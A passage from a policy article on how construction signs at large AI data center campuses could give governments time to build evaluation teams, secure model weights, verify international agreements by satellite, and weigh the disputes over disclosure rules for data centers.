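| 48 months | The growth trend, occasionally a transmission filing | Negotiate an agreement and prepare inspections | Chip numbers, and what other countries would accept |

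Six months is enough only for a government that already has a team of testers. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing models for dangerous capabilities during training as well as before release. Training the model after the campus starts would give the testers more time, over three months for a 100-day run. But if they were wrong about which developer would use the site, they could spend that time negotiating with a company that had no new model coming.

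Building a team to measure what AI systems can do takes a government about a year from nothing. Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments should have their own staff for this work. The UK announced funding for such a team in April 2023, and the team published its first test results 13 months later. On that schedule, a government that started hiring when crews cleared the land at Abilene could have published its first results about three months before the first building was fully running.

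Security takes longer, partly because it is harder to add to a finished building. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND defined five levels of protection against the theft of a model's parameters. They concluded that developers couldn't yet reach the highest level, meant to withstand the most capable states, without government help.

Land clearing at New Carlisle and Abilene came 25 to 29 months before the sites reached 1 GW. Security standards agreed at the time of clearing could still affect the later buildings, but perhaps not the first one. Officials would also have to find out where else the developer keeps copies of its models, since a thief could steal them from a less secure site.

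Hardly any campus gives four years' warning. Even Hyperion's utility application came only 38 months before its projected start, so a government planning four years ahead has to rely mostly on the growth trend. The trend may be enough to start preparing for international talks, which don't depend on any one campus.

The US and Russia needed 21 months to take the New START nuclear treaty from first formal talks to entry into force in 2011, even with decades of inspection experience. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker suggests that states get a head start on AI by developing ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and by building an incomplete checking system whose gaps they could close quickly once they agreed on rules.

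False alarms matter more for some of these actions than for others. A team of testers is useful even if a particular campus never opens, but money spent on securing that campus would be wasted. Uptime Institute expects only half of the large campuses announced since 2021 to be built, so it makes sense to hire testers based on an announcement or a trend, but to wait until land is cleared before spending heavily on one site.

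### Checking an agreement with satellite images

Several researchers want governments to use the same construction signs to check compliance with international agreements. FAS recommends satellite images as one method among several and points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already has a team that analyzes them for nuclear inspections.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods. Satellite images, energy monitoring and customs data need little or no cooperation from the country under suspicion. Data center inspections need its permission, and methods that rely on the chips need rules about hardware.

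Images would work best if countries declared their large sites first, so analysts didn't have to search a whole country. The nuclear system works similarly. Countries that accept the fullest inspections describe the buildings on each nuclear site, and inspectors can ask to visit when something doesn't match the description.

A promise to stop building at a named campus would be fairly easy to check, because new foundations and cooling equipment are visible from above. A limit on power would be harder to check. If an agreement capped each campus at 500 MW of IT power, an estimate with Epoch AI's usual margin of error would have to reach about 700 MW before analysts could be roughly 90 percent sure that the campus exceeded the cap. A country could therefore exceed the limit by a fair amount and plausibly claim that the estimate was wrong.

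Images would be little help in enforcing a limit on the size of training runs, since they can't show what the chips are doing. According to FAS, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that even power consumption is hard to work out from images.

Checking the computing itself would require access to the site or its chips. A 2025 RAND report by Baker and colleagues on verifying AI agreements proposes security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers, but much of the technology doesn't exist yet. Images could help inspectors decide which campuses to visit.

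Satellite images could also calm fears about a rival. In June 1961, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September, after new satellite photographs, the estimate was 10 to 25. Images of a half-empty data center campus could similarly correct a rival's exaggerated announcement, although they wouldn't show whether the rival had a better algorithm.

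### The dispute over disclosure

ARI, which supports disclosure, argues that grid operators without good data have to plan cautiously, which raises costs for everyone. Poor data also affects research on AI. Estimates of the energy a language model uses to answer one query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, depending on the method.

The paperwork for the proposed EIA survey would cost respondents very little by comparison, about $1.16 million a year in total, or about $830 per form.

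Companies worry more about what they would reveal. A competitor could use exact power figures and dates to work out when a developer will have more computing, and a contract could show how much the developer pays for electricity. Ed Hirs, an energy researcher at the University of Houston, told Texas Public Radio that developers would find the state's questions about finances and ownership very intrusive, and that the survey might deter some from building in Texas.

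The response in Texas suggests that confidential reporting answers much of this objection. Nearly all the projects gave the state their answers, but just over 1 percent were willing to publish them. Developers may have been more cautious because Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on data centers. But confidential reporting doesn't help forecasters outside government, who couldn't check what officials concluded from the data.

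Publishing data centers' exact locations also raises a physical security concern, since Iran has struck Amazon's data centers in the UAE. ERCOT believes some developers refused to let it publish their answers because the survey asked for exact coordinates, and it has offered to publish only the county.

Hiding an address helps less once construction begins, though, since satellites can see the site. Epoch AI also notes that it is hard to vet everyone who works on such a site. A government would lose little by publishing the location and approximate size of a large campus already under construction. It has much stronger reasons to keep secret the floor plans, details of the grid connection and the location of the tenant's models.

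The last objection is that officials will treat electricity as a measure of what an AI system can do. A government that saw a rival building a gigawatt campus might assume a much more capable model was coming and speed up its own program, even if the campus was mainly for serving users. Asking companies for chip numbers and the share of computing used for training would reduce that risk, but the EU's form covers neither.

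A legal threshold in megawatts would also go out of date as chips improve. The 2024 proposal avoided this problem by setting its threshold in operations per second, but regulators would still have had to revise it as algorithms improved.
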